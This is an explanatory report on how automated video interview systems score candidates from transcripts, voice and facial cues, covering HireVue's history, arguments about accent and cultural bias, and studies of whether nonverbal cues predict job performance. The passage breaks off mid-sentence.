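# Voice, body language and culture in automated job interview scoring

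## How automated interviews are scored and what a transcript leaves out

Automated interview scoring uses software to rate a job candidate's answers to interview questions. The interview is usually an asynchronous video interview, in which the candidate records answers to set questions with no interviewer present. The software returns a score, often one for each skill the employer cares about, and the employer uses the scores to decide whom to consider further. Employers mostly do this early in hiring, when there are many applicants and recruiters have little time. On one of the largest platforms, described in *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), candidates get five questions, with a minute to practise each and up to two minutes to record each answer.

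Text-only scoring is based on the interview transcript. Multimodal scoring also uses vocal cues (pitch, loudness, speed, pauses, accent), visual cues (gaze, smiles, nods, gestures, posture, dress and appearance), or both.

An imaginary web designer is asked on screen about a time she had to change course on an assignment. She answers, "Two weeks before launch the client changed the brief. So, um, I rebuilt the plan with the team. Cutting the second page was my idea, and we delivered on time." She pauses for about two seconds after "um", heavily stresses "my", and smiles as she gets to "on time". She speaks English with a Nigerian accent. Systems differ in what they do with her words, pause, emphasis, smile and accent.

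### Measured cues and a trained model

The older approach breaks the recording into measurements and trains a statistical model on them. Vendors mostly keep their systems private, but Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2021) built one to rate personality from mock interviews with students and online workers, and published each step in *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*.

The researchers first used IBM's speech recogniser to transcribe the interviews. A program called LIWC then compared each transcript with about 70 ready-made dictionaries, each covering one type of word. Another program removed numbers, punctuation and very common words, reduced the remaining words to stems, and counted single words and two-word phrases. The researchers discarded any word or phrase that occurred in fewer than 2% of the interviews. They also dropped the dictionary of filler words, whose scores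 hardly varied between candidates. If the recogniser omits the "um", the designer's answer has 29 words. Four of them are longer than six letters, and the proportion of such words is one of the cues. "Delivered" becomes "deliv". The word and phrase counts leave out her "my" because it is a common word, though a dictionary of pronouns would still include it.

Hickman and colleagues measured the voice with a program called openSMILE. It recorded pitch and loudness, as well as jitter and shimmer, which are tiny irregularities in pitch and loudness, respectively, from one vibration of the vocal cords to the next. The number of loudness peaks per second gave a rough measure of speaking speed, and the lengths of voiced and unvoiced stretches reflected pauses. The program took these measurements in 30-second windows that moved forward one second at a time. The researchers then summarised each measure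 by its average, spread and the shape of its distribution.

OpenFace, a program for analysing faces, estimated the intensity of 19 "action units", which are movements of particular facial muscles such as the one that lifts the corners of the mouth. It also tracked the angle of the head in three directions. The researchers calculated how closely each pair of action units moved together, because a smile that involves the muscles around the eyes may differ from one that involves only the mouth. They used raw muscle movements rather than software that labels a face "happy" or "afraid", because a candidate under stress may be trying to look calm. OpenFace can also estimate gaze, which some other systems use. This model did not use hands or clothing.

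The scoring uses many cues but mostly loses their timing, because each cue is summarized over the whole interview. The designer's pause adds a little to her average silence, her smile adds a little to the average for one muscle, and her stress on "my" slightly widens the spread of her loudness. The summaries don't record which word each of these fell on. Accent is not one of the cues, although it could still affect pitch, rhythm and the lengths of voiced stretches.

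A regression then gives each cue a weight. If x₁ to xₚ are the cues from one interview, the predicted rating is

ŷ = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₚxₚ

and training looks for the weights b that make the following quantity as small as possible, where y is the rating a human gave and the first sum runs over all the interviews:

Σ(y − ŷ)² + λ[α Σ|b| + (1 − α) Σb²]

The first part measures how far the predictions miss the human ratings. The second part penalises large weights. Without this penalty, a model with hundreds of cues and only a few hundred interviews (324, 432 and 317 in the three training samples) would fit chance patterns in the data. λ sets the strength of the penalty and α sets its type. When α is near 1, many weights fall to exactly zero, which removes those cues from the model. When α is 0, all the weights shrink but every cue stays in. Hickman and colleagues chose λ and α by trying different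 values, and tested each model on a tenth of the interviews, which they had kept out of its training.

The formula is fitted to y, a score that somebody wrote down, and contains no reference to the job. In this study, y came from either the candidate's own answers to a personality questionnaire or the ratings of people who had watched the videos. The raters were doctoral students for one sample and undergraduate assistants for the other two, all with an hour or two of training. Most of the human judgement comes in through y. If the raters took a smile for friendliness, or an unfamiliar accent for a lack of polish, the regression weights will reproduce those impressions as far as the cues allow. *To Trust, or Not to Trust?* (2019) examined how far human biases in ratings of video interviews affect models that learn from them.

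### A transcript and a rubric

Text-only scoring discards the audio and video before scoring begins. From the designer's answer, the scorer might receive only this: "Two weeks before launch the client changed the brief so I rebuilt the plan with the team. Cutting the second page was my idea and we delivered on time."

The designer stressed "my" to claim a decision as her own. The transcript doesn't show that stress, so a reader could as easily put it on "idea", which would make the sentence more modest. The transcript also omits the two-second pause and, with many recognisers, the "um", which a listener might have taken as signs of poor preparation or of care. It leaves out her smile, which could have conveyed pride, relief or good manners. It doesn't record her accent directly, but the accent can still affect the score by causing errors in the transcript. Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally*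 (2025) reported that speech recognisers mishear some speakers more often than others.

The transcript keeps all her word choices, including saying "my idea" when she could have said "we decided".

A large language model (LLM), which is trained on very large amounts of text and can follow written instructions, can rate such a transcript without further training. The prompt contains the question, the answer and a rubric, which describes what each score means. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) gives a full example, which names the skill being assessed and instructs the model to rate the answer from 1 to 5 for clarity, relevance and depth. A 5 means the answer shows the skill accurately, consistently and independently, with every point relevant and every example good. A 1 means the candidate fails to show the skill even with guidance. A 3 means the candidate can manage familiar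 procedures but needs a supervisor's help with new ones.

Human judgement enters here through the wording of the scoring criteria. Including "independently" in the description of the top score, for example, can put candidates who describe their work as shared at a disadvantage. The LLM's scores also reflect judgements absorbed from its training text and from the people who helped to train it, and nobody can list these the way they can list the weights in a regression. The approach appeals to employers because they can start without a collection of rated interviews, and *Invisible Filters* (2025) suggests that easy access and quick prototyping will draw in companies that found earlier tools too expensive or technically difficult.

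Developers also combine a speech recogniser, an LLM and a synthetic voice into systems that conduct the interview as well as record it. *Evaluating Speech-to-Text x LLM x Text-to-Speech Combinations for AI Interview Systems* (2025) examined systems whose assessment of "soft skills" followed a European scale for language ability and covered fluency, vocabulary, grammar, argument and engagement with the topic. A second LLM then used the transcript to mark the quality of that assessment out of ten. A transcript is an odd place to look for fluency, which ordinarily refers largely to pace and hesitation, because it preserves little of either.

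Text can also be scored without prompting an LLM, as in the hybrid commercial tool that Avery and colleagues studied. The tool transcribes the answer and passes the text through RoBERTa, an earlier kind of language model, which the tool's developers had refined on interview transcripts. RoBERTa turns the answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and phrasing. The tool also records which words occur, regardless of order, so saying "team" can raise a candidate's teamwork score. Both sets of numbers go into a ridge regression, which is the formula above with α set to 0.

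The targets for that regression came from experts, who rated more than 125,000 interviews, with two or three of them scoring each answer. They used scales that describe the behaviour expected at each of five levels, from novice to expert, and met regularly to keep their ratings consistent. The tool scores every answer for communication and for the skill the question is meant to test, such as adaptability, then averages all the scores into a final score between 0 and 5. It does not use tone, expression or the room behind the candidate directly, but these may affect the score indirectly if the experts worked from recordings. An expert who liked a candidate's voice would have rated the answer somewhat higher, and the regression would have been fitted to predict that higher rating from the words. It is hard to say in advance how much of this effect would remain in a model that uses only words.

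### Sound and picture straight into the model

Newer models accept audio or video as input, so they can rate an answer without first transcribing it. The model converts short stretches of sound and video frames into the same kind of internal numbers it uses for words. It processes these together with the prompt and the rubric, then writes out a rating. *最新研究：頂尖語音 AI 模型評分存偏見 美英口音最高分* (何, 2026) names four models that a University of Washington-led team used to rate speech this way on a seven-point scale: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-Audio 1.5, and the open model Qwen 3 Omni.

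In principle, the model now receives the designer's whole performance, including its timing, so it can relate the stress to "my" and the pause to the sentence after it. With audio alone, it still misses the smile, except for any effect the smile has on the sound of the voice. Many models that take video process only a sample of the frames, so they may miss a brief expression. The model also receives the accent. An engineer who builds a regression can leave out pitch by deleting a column, but this model has no such column. Instructing it to ignore accent may not work, so the effect of the instruction has to be tested.

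People still write the rubric and the prompt, and they can review the result. *OASIS* (2026) describes a platform for many kinds of assessment built around that division of labour. Evaluators write their own rubrics, and the software converts each one into a prompt and sends text, transcripts or video to a suitable model. It also keeps a record linking the rubric version to the model's output and the final score, which an evaluator can overrule.

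### How much employers use each kind

Estimates of how many employers use AI interviews vary widely with the question and who asks it. *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports a poll by the hiring-software company Greenhouse of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in Australia, Germany, Ireland, Britain and the United States. It found that 52% already use structured AI interviews and 73% either use them or plan to within a year. Greenhouse has a commercial interest in the answer, and "AI interview" can cover a live conversation with a machine as well as a scored recording. In July, *87% of Employers Use AI to Hire* (O'Bannon, 2026) reported a survey of hiring managers that used a narrower category, video interviews. Only 18% used AI for these, although 87% used it somewhere in recruiting. The 18% is probably the better guide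 to the use of AI in recorded interviews.

British figures also suggest caution. The Global Recruiter's *AI Job Interviews Prove Unpopular* (2026) cites a finding by CIPD, the professional body for human resources, that 44% of organisations use AI in recruitment, but this figure covers much besides interviews. CIPD's *Resourcing and talent planning 2026* (2026) calls the adoption of many recruitment technologies "fairly limited". ISE's *How are employers using AI in early careers recruitment?* (2025) found that, among employers of students and graduates, people still conducted almost all in-person interviews in late 2025, though 62% of these employers expected to use AI somewhere in recruitment.

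None of these figures separates text-only from multimodal scoring, so any estimate of the split has to rely on what is known about particular products. Text-only scoring has the best-documented large-scale use. More than 60% of Fortune 100 companies used the platform that Avery and colleagues studied, and it had hosted over 70 million interviews, although employers on it can have people do the scoring instead. Facial analysis has become less common among the big vendors since HireVue, one of the largest, removed it from its product. Yulia Tsvetkov, who led the University of Washington research, says that companies are already deploying models that take in sound directly, but there is no count of how many use them to score interviews.

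### Validity, bias and how to test for them

An interview rating is the score that a person or a machine gives an interview, while job performance is how well the candidate later does the work. People easily confuse the two because a model that closely reproduces recruiters' ratings looks accurate. It does predict those ratings accurately, but if the recruiters were poor judges, it also reproduces their poor judgements.

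Validity is how well a score predicts or measures what it is meant to, so a claim of validity needs to specify what that is. Hickman and colleagues compared their machine scores with human ratings of personality, and with school grades and admission tests, but not with job performance, as a research brief from SIOP, the American society for industrial and organisational psychology, points out. Avery and colleagues looked at whether candidates had a new job or role a year later, which is closer to what an employer wants to know but is still little evidence of how well anyone did the work.

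Voice and body language should be judged by their incremental validity, which is how much they improve prediction beyond the cues already in use. Suppose that a score from words alone accounts for 10% of the variation in later job performance, and a score from words and voice accounts for 12%. Voice could add only these two percentage points even if it accounted for 8% by itself, if confident speakers also tend to give better answers.

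Two groups can differ in their average scores without any fault in the measurement. Perhaps more people in one group have done similar work before, and candidates with equal ability get equal scores whichever group they belong to. Measurement bias is the case where they do not: people of equal ability receive different scores because of their group. Writing S for the score, A for ability and G for the group, a score is free of bias in this sense, on average, if

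E[S | A, G] = E[S | A]

so that once ability is known, the group tells one nothing more about the expected score. Bias can also exist where the averages are equal, if the group that the scoring penalises happens to be the abler one. The trouble in practice is that nobody observes A. Researchers substitute something else for it, often human ratings, which may have the same bias as the machine.

Any interview partly picks up self-presentation, or impression management, which is how candidates try to shape the impression they make. One form is self-promotion, openly claiming merit, which can be honest or deceptive. The designer promotes herself through her words when she says "my idea" and through her voice when she stresses "my". Candidates can also rehearse in a recorded interview. Some students in the study by Hickman and colleagues recorded their answers three or more times to come across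 better. Whether these efforts count as noise or as a skill depends on the job.

The matched-guise test can isolate the effect of one cue at a time without a measure of answer quality. The experimenter keeps the words the same and changes only the speaker's apparent accent or identity. If the ratings then differ, the quality of the answer cannot be the reason. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports that the University of Washington researchers applied this idea to AI models by having people with different accents read the same script. Speakers also differ in pitch and pace, so a careful version uses several speakers for each accent, or one voice that can produce all the accents.

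## Three positions on what an interview score should count

The employer gets the imaginary web designer's words, her stress on "my", her smile and her accent in one recording, and people disagree about which of these should affect her score. Several vendors now hold that only the words should. Researchers who build multimodal systems see delivery as part of what an interview is meant to assess, and consider a score incomplete without it. Some psychologists and critics of the industry doubt that any single standard of good self-presentation suits candidates from different cultures. Some of them would broaden the standard, and others would stop machines from applying one at all.

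HireVue has defended two of these positions in turn, which makes its history a convenient way into the argument.

### How HireVue stopped scoring faces

HireVue, based in Utah, added automated assessment to its video-interview software in 2014. By late 2019 more than 100 employers used the assessments, including Hilton and Unilever, as Harwell reported in *A face-scanning algorithm increasingly decides whether you deserve the job* (2019). A standard session took 30 minutes and had half a dozen questions. Nathan Mondragon, the company's chief industrial-organisational psychologist, said that a session could yield up to 500,000 data points and that facial movements could make up 29% of a person's score. The rest came from the person's words and the sound of their voice. The software used the face to estimate, for instance, how excited a candidate seemed about a task, or how they would behave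 around angry customers.

To train a model for a particular job, HireVue had people already doing that job, from the best performers to the worst, take the assessment. It then matched their answers with records of their work, such as whether they met sales quotas and how fast they resolved customers' calls. An advantage of this system is that y, in the regression described earlier, measured work rather than somebody's impression of a video. But it also gave the highest scores to candidates who looked and sounded like the firm's existing successful employees. If a firm had always hired people who smile a lot, its top sellers would also smile a lot, and the model could learn to score smiling highly.

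Loren Larsen, then chief technology officer, argued that the system was fairer than recruiters, who turn people down for their looks, their shoes or the way they tuck in a shirt. Larsen said an algorithm removes most of that. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, called the product "pseudoscience" and "a license to discriminate". The neuroscientist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who had just led a review of more than 1,000 papers on facial expression, made the narrower objection that software had become good at detecting facial movements but was still poor at working out what they meant. People scowl when they are angry, but also when they are concentrating or confused, so a system that took every scowl for bad temper would turn away good sales staff.

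On 6 November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, complained about HireVue to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices in the United States. EPIC (2019) accused HireVue of falsely denying that it used facial recognition and of using a secret algorithm to judge applicants by their appearance. HireVue said it had done nothing illegal.

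HireVue announced on 12 January 2021 that it had given up visual analysis. Its press release (HireVue, 2021) dated the removal from new assessments to early 2020, and *HireVue discontinues facial analysis screening*, from SHRM, the American society for human resource managers, gives the month as March.

HireVue gave two reasons for dropping facial monitoring. First, its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, wrote in *Industry leadership* (2021) that software for analysing language had improved so much that non-verbal data no longer added significant predictive power to the words. In an interview reported by Kahn in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021), she said that non-verbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases, and about 4% in jobs with a lot of customer contact. Second, the chief executive, Kevin Parker, said that such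 a small gain was not worth having when the public was so worried about bias.

Zuloaga's 0.25% and Mondragon's 29% probably measure different things. Mondragon was describing the largest share of a score that could come from the face, while Zuloaga seems to have been describing incremental validity, or how much facial data improves prediction beyond the other data. Zuloaga told SHRM that what people say and what their faces do often align closely. If so, a model can give weight to both and still predict almost as well with only one. The language software had also improved between the two statements.

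Neither reason implies that scoring faces is wrong in principle. Parker said that facial analysis "was adding some value for customers", according to a Wired report preserved in the AI Incident Database. A company that drops a cue because the gain is small and the controversy large could start using it again if either changed. The critics' objections would still apply even if the gain were bigger.

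HireVue continued to score applicants' voices after it stopped analysing their faces. EPIC (2021) welcomed the announcement but complained that the company would still analyse speech and intonation, which it said posed similar risks to privacy and of discrimination. Zuloaga confirmed to SHRM that pauses and tone were still small factors in the model and that the company was reviewing them for bias. By October 2021, *HireVue's Assessment Science*, a white paper by four of the company's scientists (Leutner, Liff and colleagues, 2021), described a typical interview score as based on the content of transcribed answers. Other vendors also moved towards scoring what applicants say. SHRM's *Employers fear using AI candidate assessments* gives the example of Talent Select AI, a Milwaukee company that assesses personality and motivation from the words in a transcript.

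HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* rules out scoring facial expressions, body language, surroundings or tone of voice. The scoring works the same way as the RoBERTa-based tool that Avery and colleagues studied, using 19 language models, each refined for a single competency such as adaptability. In a more recent guide for corporate buyers, HireVue says its interview scoring also ignores accent and dialect.

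The same guide covers a newer product, AI Interviewer, which conducts the conversation itself. It can include a score for English proficiency, which uses the candidate's audio to assess fluency and pronunciation, among other things. So "only the words" is a rule for one of HireVue's products, and the company makes an exception when it wants to measure spoken English. The exception is easy to defend, but by making it HireVue concedes that sound can sometimes be relevant.

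### The case for scoring only the words

An interview is a kind of test, so it should measure what the job requires. HireVue's psychologists try to establish those requirements before any candidate records an answer. In an audit that HireVue (2020) published, the psychologist Richard Landers describes how they ask 10 to 15 high performers in the job, and as many of their managers, which competencies matter and which a new employee must have on the first day. They then choose questions aimed at those competencies. For dependability, for example, they ask the candidate to describe a time when other priorities made it hard to keep a commitment, what she did and how it turned out.

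Only the content of her answer bears on her dependability: how serious the clash was, whether she warned anyone, and whether the work got done. Supporters of text-only scoring can grant that a lively face makes the story more pleasant to listen to, while denying that it makes the candidate more dependable.

Voice and picture also reveal traits the employer should not weigh, such as sex, approximate age, ethnicity, some disabilities and often where a person grew up. Leutner and colleagues argue that human raters draw inferences from interviews that are unrelated to the job, and that scoring the text can make the process fairer. Outside the company, Merve Hickok, a lecturer on AI ethics and former human resources executive, told SHRM that facial expressions change with culture, context and disability, and that candidates can fake them. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University,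 said in the same article that screening should not rely on signals unrelated to job performance. A candidate can prepare a better example for her next interview, but she can do much less about her accent or a face that illness has left partly immobile.

HireVue emphasizes consistency, but the case for scoring only the words has to rest on relevance, because a system that scores faces can be just as consistent. Interviewers have different tastes, and the same interviewer may judge differently at nine in the morning and at five in the afternoon, so a candidate's result can depend on who sees her and when. With HireVue's model, every candidate gets the same questions and is scored by the same criteria. Mondragon and Larsen said much the same in 2019 about a system that scored faces. A program that takes a point off everyone who fails to smile is also consistent.

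Another advantage of text is that people can check it. HireVue says it can identify the sentences and phrases that drove a score, and a recruiter who reads them may decide that the model was wrong. A recruiter told that a candidate's loudness varied less than average can do very little to check the score.

Even on its own terms, this position needs transcripts that are accurate for every speaker. HireVue says its recogniser gets under 10% of English words wrong on average, and the company sends a recording to a human when confidence in the transcript is extremely low. That average can hide higher error rates for some speakers, and the Pulitzer Center's *Are AI Hiring Tools Racist and Ableist?* (2023) warned that software might unfairly reject people with accents or speech impairments because it mishears them. According to Kahn, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's firm had already audited HireVue's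 algorithms and recommended investigating how the system treats different accents. The firm also found that minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know", which the system had trouble scoring and passed to human reviewers.

The other difficulty is with the ratings the model learns from. Landers explains that HireVue's evaluators rated the videos, so their reactions to a face or an accent could affect the score indirectly. Someone who believes strictly in scoring only the words would have the evaluators, like the model, work only from transcripts. HireVue could correctly answer that a model limited to text can copy a rater's reaction to an accent only to the extent that the words reveal the accent. The size of the problem therefore depends on how much a transcript reveals about how a candidate looks and sounds.

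### The case for including voice and body

In many jobs, speaking is the work. A call-centre agent who explains the refund policy accurately, but in a tone that enrages the caller, has done only half the job. A transcript of the call would show the accurate explanation but not the tone.

Laurent Son Nguyen and Daniel Gatica-Perez, of the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland, have built scoring systems that go to the opposite extreme and ignore the words. For *I Would Hire You in a Minute* they used recordings of 62 people applying for a job recruiting strangers on the street for psychology studies. Their software measured how long the applicant and the interviewer each spoke, how often they paused, the pitch, loudness and speed of their speech, and how much they moved. These cues alone partly predicted how human resources professionals rated the applicants, even when they came from a single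 question and answer. The applicant's voice was the most useful source.

Nguyen and Gatica-Perez observe that recruiters know very little about the applicants they meet, and that non-verbal behaviour is important in forming first impressions of strangers. The earlier psychological studies they review found that applicants who made more eye contact, smiled more and nodded more were more likely to be hired and seemed more competent. A similar earlier study, *Hire Me* (2014), found that the applicant's voice and the interviewer's movements predicted recruiters' ratings, but that questionnaires employers often use in selection did not predict them at all.

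Human interviewers respond to delivery whether or not anyone has told them to, and supporters of multimodal scoring can build an argument on this. A candidate who passes a text-only screening will usually meet a person next, and that person will hear her voice. Leaving the voice out of the first score only postpones the judgement to a stage where nobody can inspect it. An engineer can remove pitch from a model and see which scores change, which is impossible with a recruiter. HireVue's officers made a version of this argument when the company still scored faces, and Larsen called the thinking of human recruiters the "ultimate black box".

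The weak point is the assumption that recruiters should respond to the things they do respond to. All 62 applicants in the Swiss study got the job regardless of how they performed, and the software predicted the impressions they made, not how well they later worked. *Perceived Conscientiousness and Openness to Experience* (Martin-Raugh, Leong and colleagues, 2023), a study from the testing organisation ETS, found that the link between delivery and the decision to hire runs partly through the personality that the judge perceives. Delivery is useful evidence if judges perceive personality correctly, but if they don't, a model trained on their judgements will repeat their mistakes.

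A better argument for multimodal scoring is that a transcript loses the intonation speakers rely on to hold their sentences together. Suppose a candidate says, "We'd lost the, the contract had gone, so I rang them. Every one. Myself." A listener hardly notices the false start, and the two short phrases at the end sound determined. On paper the answer looks disorganised, and it looks worse if the speech recogniser puts the full stops in the wrong places. A fluent speaker can therefore produce a poor transcript, and a scorer that rewards well-formed prose will give higher scores to candidates who talk the way people write.

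Many of the qualities employers want scored also come from scales that psychologists wrote for people who could see the candidate. In *Invisible Filters*, Pooja Rao and co-authors had LLMs rate interviewees for "positive impression", which they defined as a lasting effect that non-verbal behaviour influences. One statement the models rated was that the interviewee "looked competent", although they had only transcripts to judge from.

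Rao and co-authors found that LLMs scored Indian candidates' transcripts below British ones. They name the missing tone and body language as a limitation of their study and call for multimodal inputs in future work. The engineers Nguyen and Gatica-Perez add such cues because they help predict ratings. Rao and co-authors instead want them studied because tone and body language could amplify cultural differences in how candidates tell stories and promote themselves, so a study of text alone might understate the gap. They are asking researchers to measure the full extent of a possible harm, which is not a reason for employers to start scoring smiles.

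In the most defensible version of this position, an employer would score delivery only where a job analysis shows that the work depends on it, and would score only the relevant aspects. HireVue's own account partly supports this. Its non-verbal data was more useful for customer-facing jobs, and Zuloaga acknowledged that facial movements such as smiling correlated with performance in some of them. A hotel might therefore score warmth of voice when hiring receptionists but not accountants. It would still have to separate warmth from accent, and in the European Union it would face a ban on most inference of emotion at work.

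### The case against a single standard

Jeanne Tsai, a psychologist at Stanford University, gives reasons to doubt that everyone would recognise warmth in a voice. Tsai studies ideal affect, the emotional states that people value and want to feel. Some cultures value excitement more and others value calm more, and job applicants try to show the state they have learned to regard as right.

Two people can therefore both do their best and make opposite impressions. A candidate who values calm speaks evenly because they think capable people do, but an interviewer who values excitement takes the even voice for a lack of interest. In Stanford News' *Stanford study shows how job candidates show their emotions may result in hiring disparities*, Tsai says people think their gut feelings reveal another person's character, when those feelings also reflect people's own culture. Tsai recommends that employers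 broaden the range of emotional qualities they look for in an ideal applicant.

Lucy Zhang Bencharit, who worked with Tsai on the research, applies the point to the popular practice of hiring for "cultural fit". Bencharit argues that employers who do this assume there is only one way to thrive in their organisation, although a calm and level-headed employee may do better than a passionate one at many tasks. Recent immigrants, who have had the least experience in American workplaces, may lose the most. Tsai suspects that the same preference helps explain why Asian Americans so often stall in middle management.

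Tsai and Bencharit were writing about human employers, but their argument also applies directly to software. HireVue's 2019 system used the face to estimate how excited a candidate seemed, and it learned what to reward from people who had already succeeded at the hiring firm. Removing facial analysis does not solve the problem, because candidates also express enthusiasm in words. A candidate who says "I am passionate about the work" has put her ideal affect into the transcript, so anyone who accepts Tsai's argument has reason to object to text-only scoring as well.

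Critics of the single standard differ on what should replace it. The mildest change is to rewrite the rubric so that steady interest and open excitement count equally as signs of motivation. A more demanding one is to compare candidates with others from their own background. Rao and co-authors want developers to write the criteria with recruiters from outside the West and to test their models on material from each region. They also want the software to explain a low score, so that a recruiter who knows the candidate's culture can judge whether it reflects a weak answer or a cultural difference in manner. They would make the software slightly less smooth to use, so that recruiters have reason to stop and question it. They fear that otherwise candidates will learn to speak in the way the model scores highly and lose their own way of speaking.

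Other critics oppose letting machines judge self-presentation at all. Hickok rejects the assumption that intonation, word choice or the complexity of a person's words has any credible causal link with success at work. By that argument, scoring such features from text alone is no more justified than scoring the voice. Luke Stark, who studies emotion and AI, warned in 2019 that employers would trust these scores because of the "charisma of numbers", and that each new employee might end up modelled on the last. Jaime Andrade, a state representative in Illinois who co-sponsored a law requiring employers to explain such systems and get candidates' consent, asked whether the model employee was a white man, a white woman or someone who smiles a lot.

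These critics do not all want the same thing. Stoyanovich objects to irrelevant signals, but she told SHRM that going back to screening applications by hand "would be ludicrous". In 2021 EPIC called for a moratorium on facial recognition, a much narrower demand than an end to automated interviews.

Replacing automated scoring with human scoring would not remove the standard. The employers in Tsai's research were people, and they still preferred excitement. HireVue lets candidates opt out of AI scoring, but a recruiter then rates their answers with the same rubric.

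Judging people by the norms of their own culture requires somebody to decide which culture that is. The web designer with the Nigerian accent may have grown up in Lagos, or in London with parents from Lagos, or have moved between the two. She may also not want her employer to guess. Some jobs also have norms that the employer didn't invent. If a hotel's guests like enthusiasm, a calm receptionist may be worse at that job, whatever the reason for the calm. Tsai's argument is strongest where excitement has nothing to do with the work and the interviewer simply likes it.

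### What each position has to be right about

Much of this disagreement is about facts, specifically how much voice and body language add to the prediction of job performance once the words have been taken into account. The case for scoring only the words depends on their adding little, and the case for including them depends on their adding enough to be useful, at least in jobs that consist largely of talking. HireVue's percentages favour scoring only the words, but they come from a vendor explaining its own decision. Studies that predict recruiters' ratings can't settle the question, because those ratings are not measures of job performance.

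The objection to a single standard depends on how much self-presentation differs between cultures, and on whether those differences are large compared with the differences between individuals. A single standard does little harm if the cultural differences are small. If they are large, the remedy depends on where they appear. Scoring only the transcript would be an easy and effective remedy for differences confined to smiles and tone. But the transcript would still contain differences in what people choose to say, such as whether they say "I" or "we" and how they build a story, along with the speech recogniser's mistakes. Removing the sound and picture would then leave the lower score in place and make its cause harder to see.

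Multimodal scoring also needs models that can use a voice or a face only for the employer's intended purpose. The speech a model uses to score clarity and composure also carries an accent. If the model cannot separate them, its use cannot be defended on the grounds that speaking is part of the job, because the score would partly measure the candidate's origin rather than communication.

Anyone who wants to judge candidates by norms suited to their culture has to show that the adjustment removes the unfair part of a difference in scores, keeps the part that reflects ability, and uses only information an employer may properly ask for. If that is impossible, people persuaded by Tsai would have to choose between using a broader rubric for everyone and keeping self-presentation out of machine scoring.

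## Whether tone and body language predict job performance

It is well established that tone and body language sway interviewers. Few studies have tested whether they also predict job performance, and those studies are mostly small and their results conflict. People who argue about tone and body language in interviews often treat these two claims as one.

### What sways interviewers

*Speaking without words* (Martín-Raugh, Kell and colleagues, 2022) provides the broadest evidence. It pooled 63 studies covering 4,868 people and correlated each nonverbal cue with interview ratings. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation, and its square gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Professional appearance correlated .62 with ratings, eye contact .45 and head movement .43. Eye contact and ratings therefore share about a fifth of their variation.

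The team expected interviewers to rely mostly on quick, intuitive judgement, and expected some kinds of interview to make them think harder. But the structure, medium and length of the interview made little difference. A fixed list of questions therefore probably won't stop raters from reacting to a candidate's clothes, which should worry anyone who trains a model on human ratings. Appearance and facial expressions also had stronger effects in studies where more of the interviewees were women.

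In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Martín-Raugh adds that a stigmatised appearance, such as a port wine stain, a visible tattoo or pregnancy, was the only cue that counted against candidates. The cues had stronger effects in laboratory experiments than in the field. Martín-Raugh suggests that people playing applicants have little reason to answer well, so their manner can influence the rating more. Experimenters can also exaggerate a cue, for instance by having an actor stare at the floor throughout, which few real applicants do. The influence of eye contact in real hiring is therefore probably below .45.

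Individual movements may matter less than these averages suggest. *Nonverbal Behavior in Selection Interviews* (Tescari and Bangerter, 2024) used 70 mock interviews that human resources professionals had watched in full and rated. Other judges watched one minute of each interview without sound and measured nine movements, including smiles, gestures, downward glances and lip-licking. None was significantly related to the professionals' ratings. But when judges gave an overall impression of a minute without sound, perceived anxiety correlated −.64 with those ratings and perceived professionalism correlated .56. One minute is a short time for measuring separate movements, but interviewers seem to respond to a general impression that a program adding up those movements could largely miss.

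Other experiments keep the candidate's pitch the same and change only how people receive it. Juliana Schroeder and Nicholas Epley (2015), in *The Sound of Intellect*, had people watch, hear or read job candidates' pitches for why an employer should hire them. Those who heard a pitch thought the candidate more competent, thoughtful and intelligent than those who read it, and were more interested in hiring the candidate. Professional recruiters reacted the same way. Hearing a pitch still had this advantage when someone other than the candidate read the written pitch aloud. Adding video to the audio made no further difference.

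These experiments show that candidates seem more intelligent when heard than when read, but they do not establish which impression is more accurate. They also do not show that text-only scoring harms any particular candidate. If an employer reads every answer, all the candidates lose the benefit of being heard, and their ranking changes only if some would have gained more from it than others.

A transcript also keeps some of what people usually associate with the voice. In two online studies by Deborah Powell of the University of Guelph and colleagues, with 72 and 411 participants, observers rated an anxious interviewee lower than a calm one whether they listened to the interview or read the transcript. The researchers had expected reading to hide the anxiety.

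### Why influence on ratings proves little about the job

Eye contact raises interview ratings, and those ratings predict job performance to some extent, but these two correlations do not imply that eye contact itself predicts performance.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, re-estimated how well common selection methods predict performance. They put structured interviews, which use set questions and scoring rules, at .42 on average, the highest figure for any method. Let a be the correlation between eye contact and ratings (.45), b the correlation between ratings and performance (.42), and c the unknown correlation between eye contact and performance. Three correlations among the same three measures have to be compatible with one another, which requires that

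1 + 2abc − a² − b² − c² ≥ 0

Solving this for c gives

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) ≤ c ≤ ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Here ab is .189 and the square root is √(.7975 × .8236), or .810, so c can lie anywhere from about −.62 to nearly 1. The published figures are consistent with people who hold eye contact being much worse at the job than people who don't, or much better.

A negative value is possible because a rating depends on several things. Suppose interviewers give credit for both good answers and a steady gaze. The credit for good answers could make the ratings predictive overall, even if the people with the steadiest gaze did somewhat worse at the job. The middle of the range, .19, is the value we would expect if gaze had no connection with performance beyond what the ratings already capture.

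Values near either end are unlikely. The .42 is also an average, and Sackett, in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, urges readers to consider the variation around such averages. But even more precise estimates of a and b would not determine c, so researchers have to measure the cue and job performance in the same people.

### Studies that measured the work

To test whether tone and body language predict job performance, researchers usually interview people who already have jobs and ask their supervisors how well they perform. Motowidlo and Burnett (1995), in *Aural and Visual Sources of Validity in Structured Employment Interviews*, recorded simulated interviews with 40 managers at three utility companies. Students rated the managers, and their ratings correlated .36 with the supervisors' when they had both sound and picture, .33 with sound only, and .32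 with picture only.

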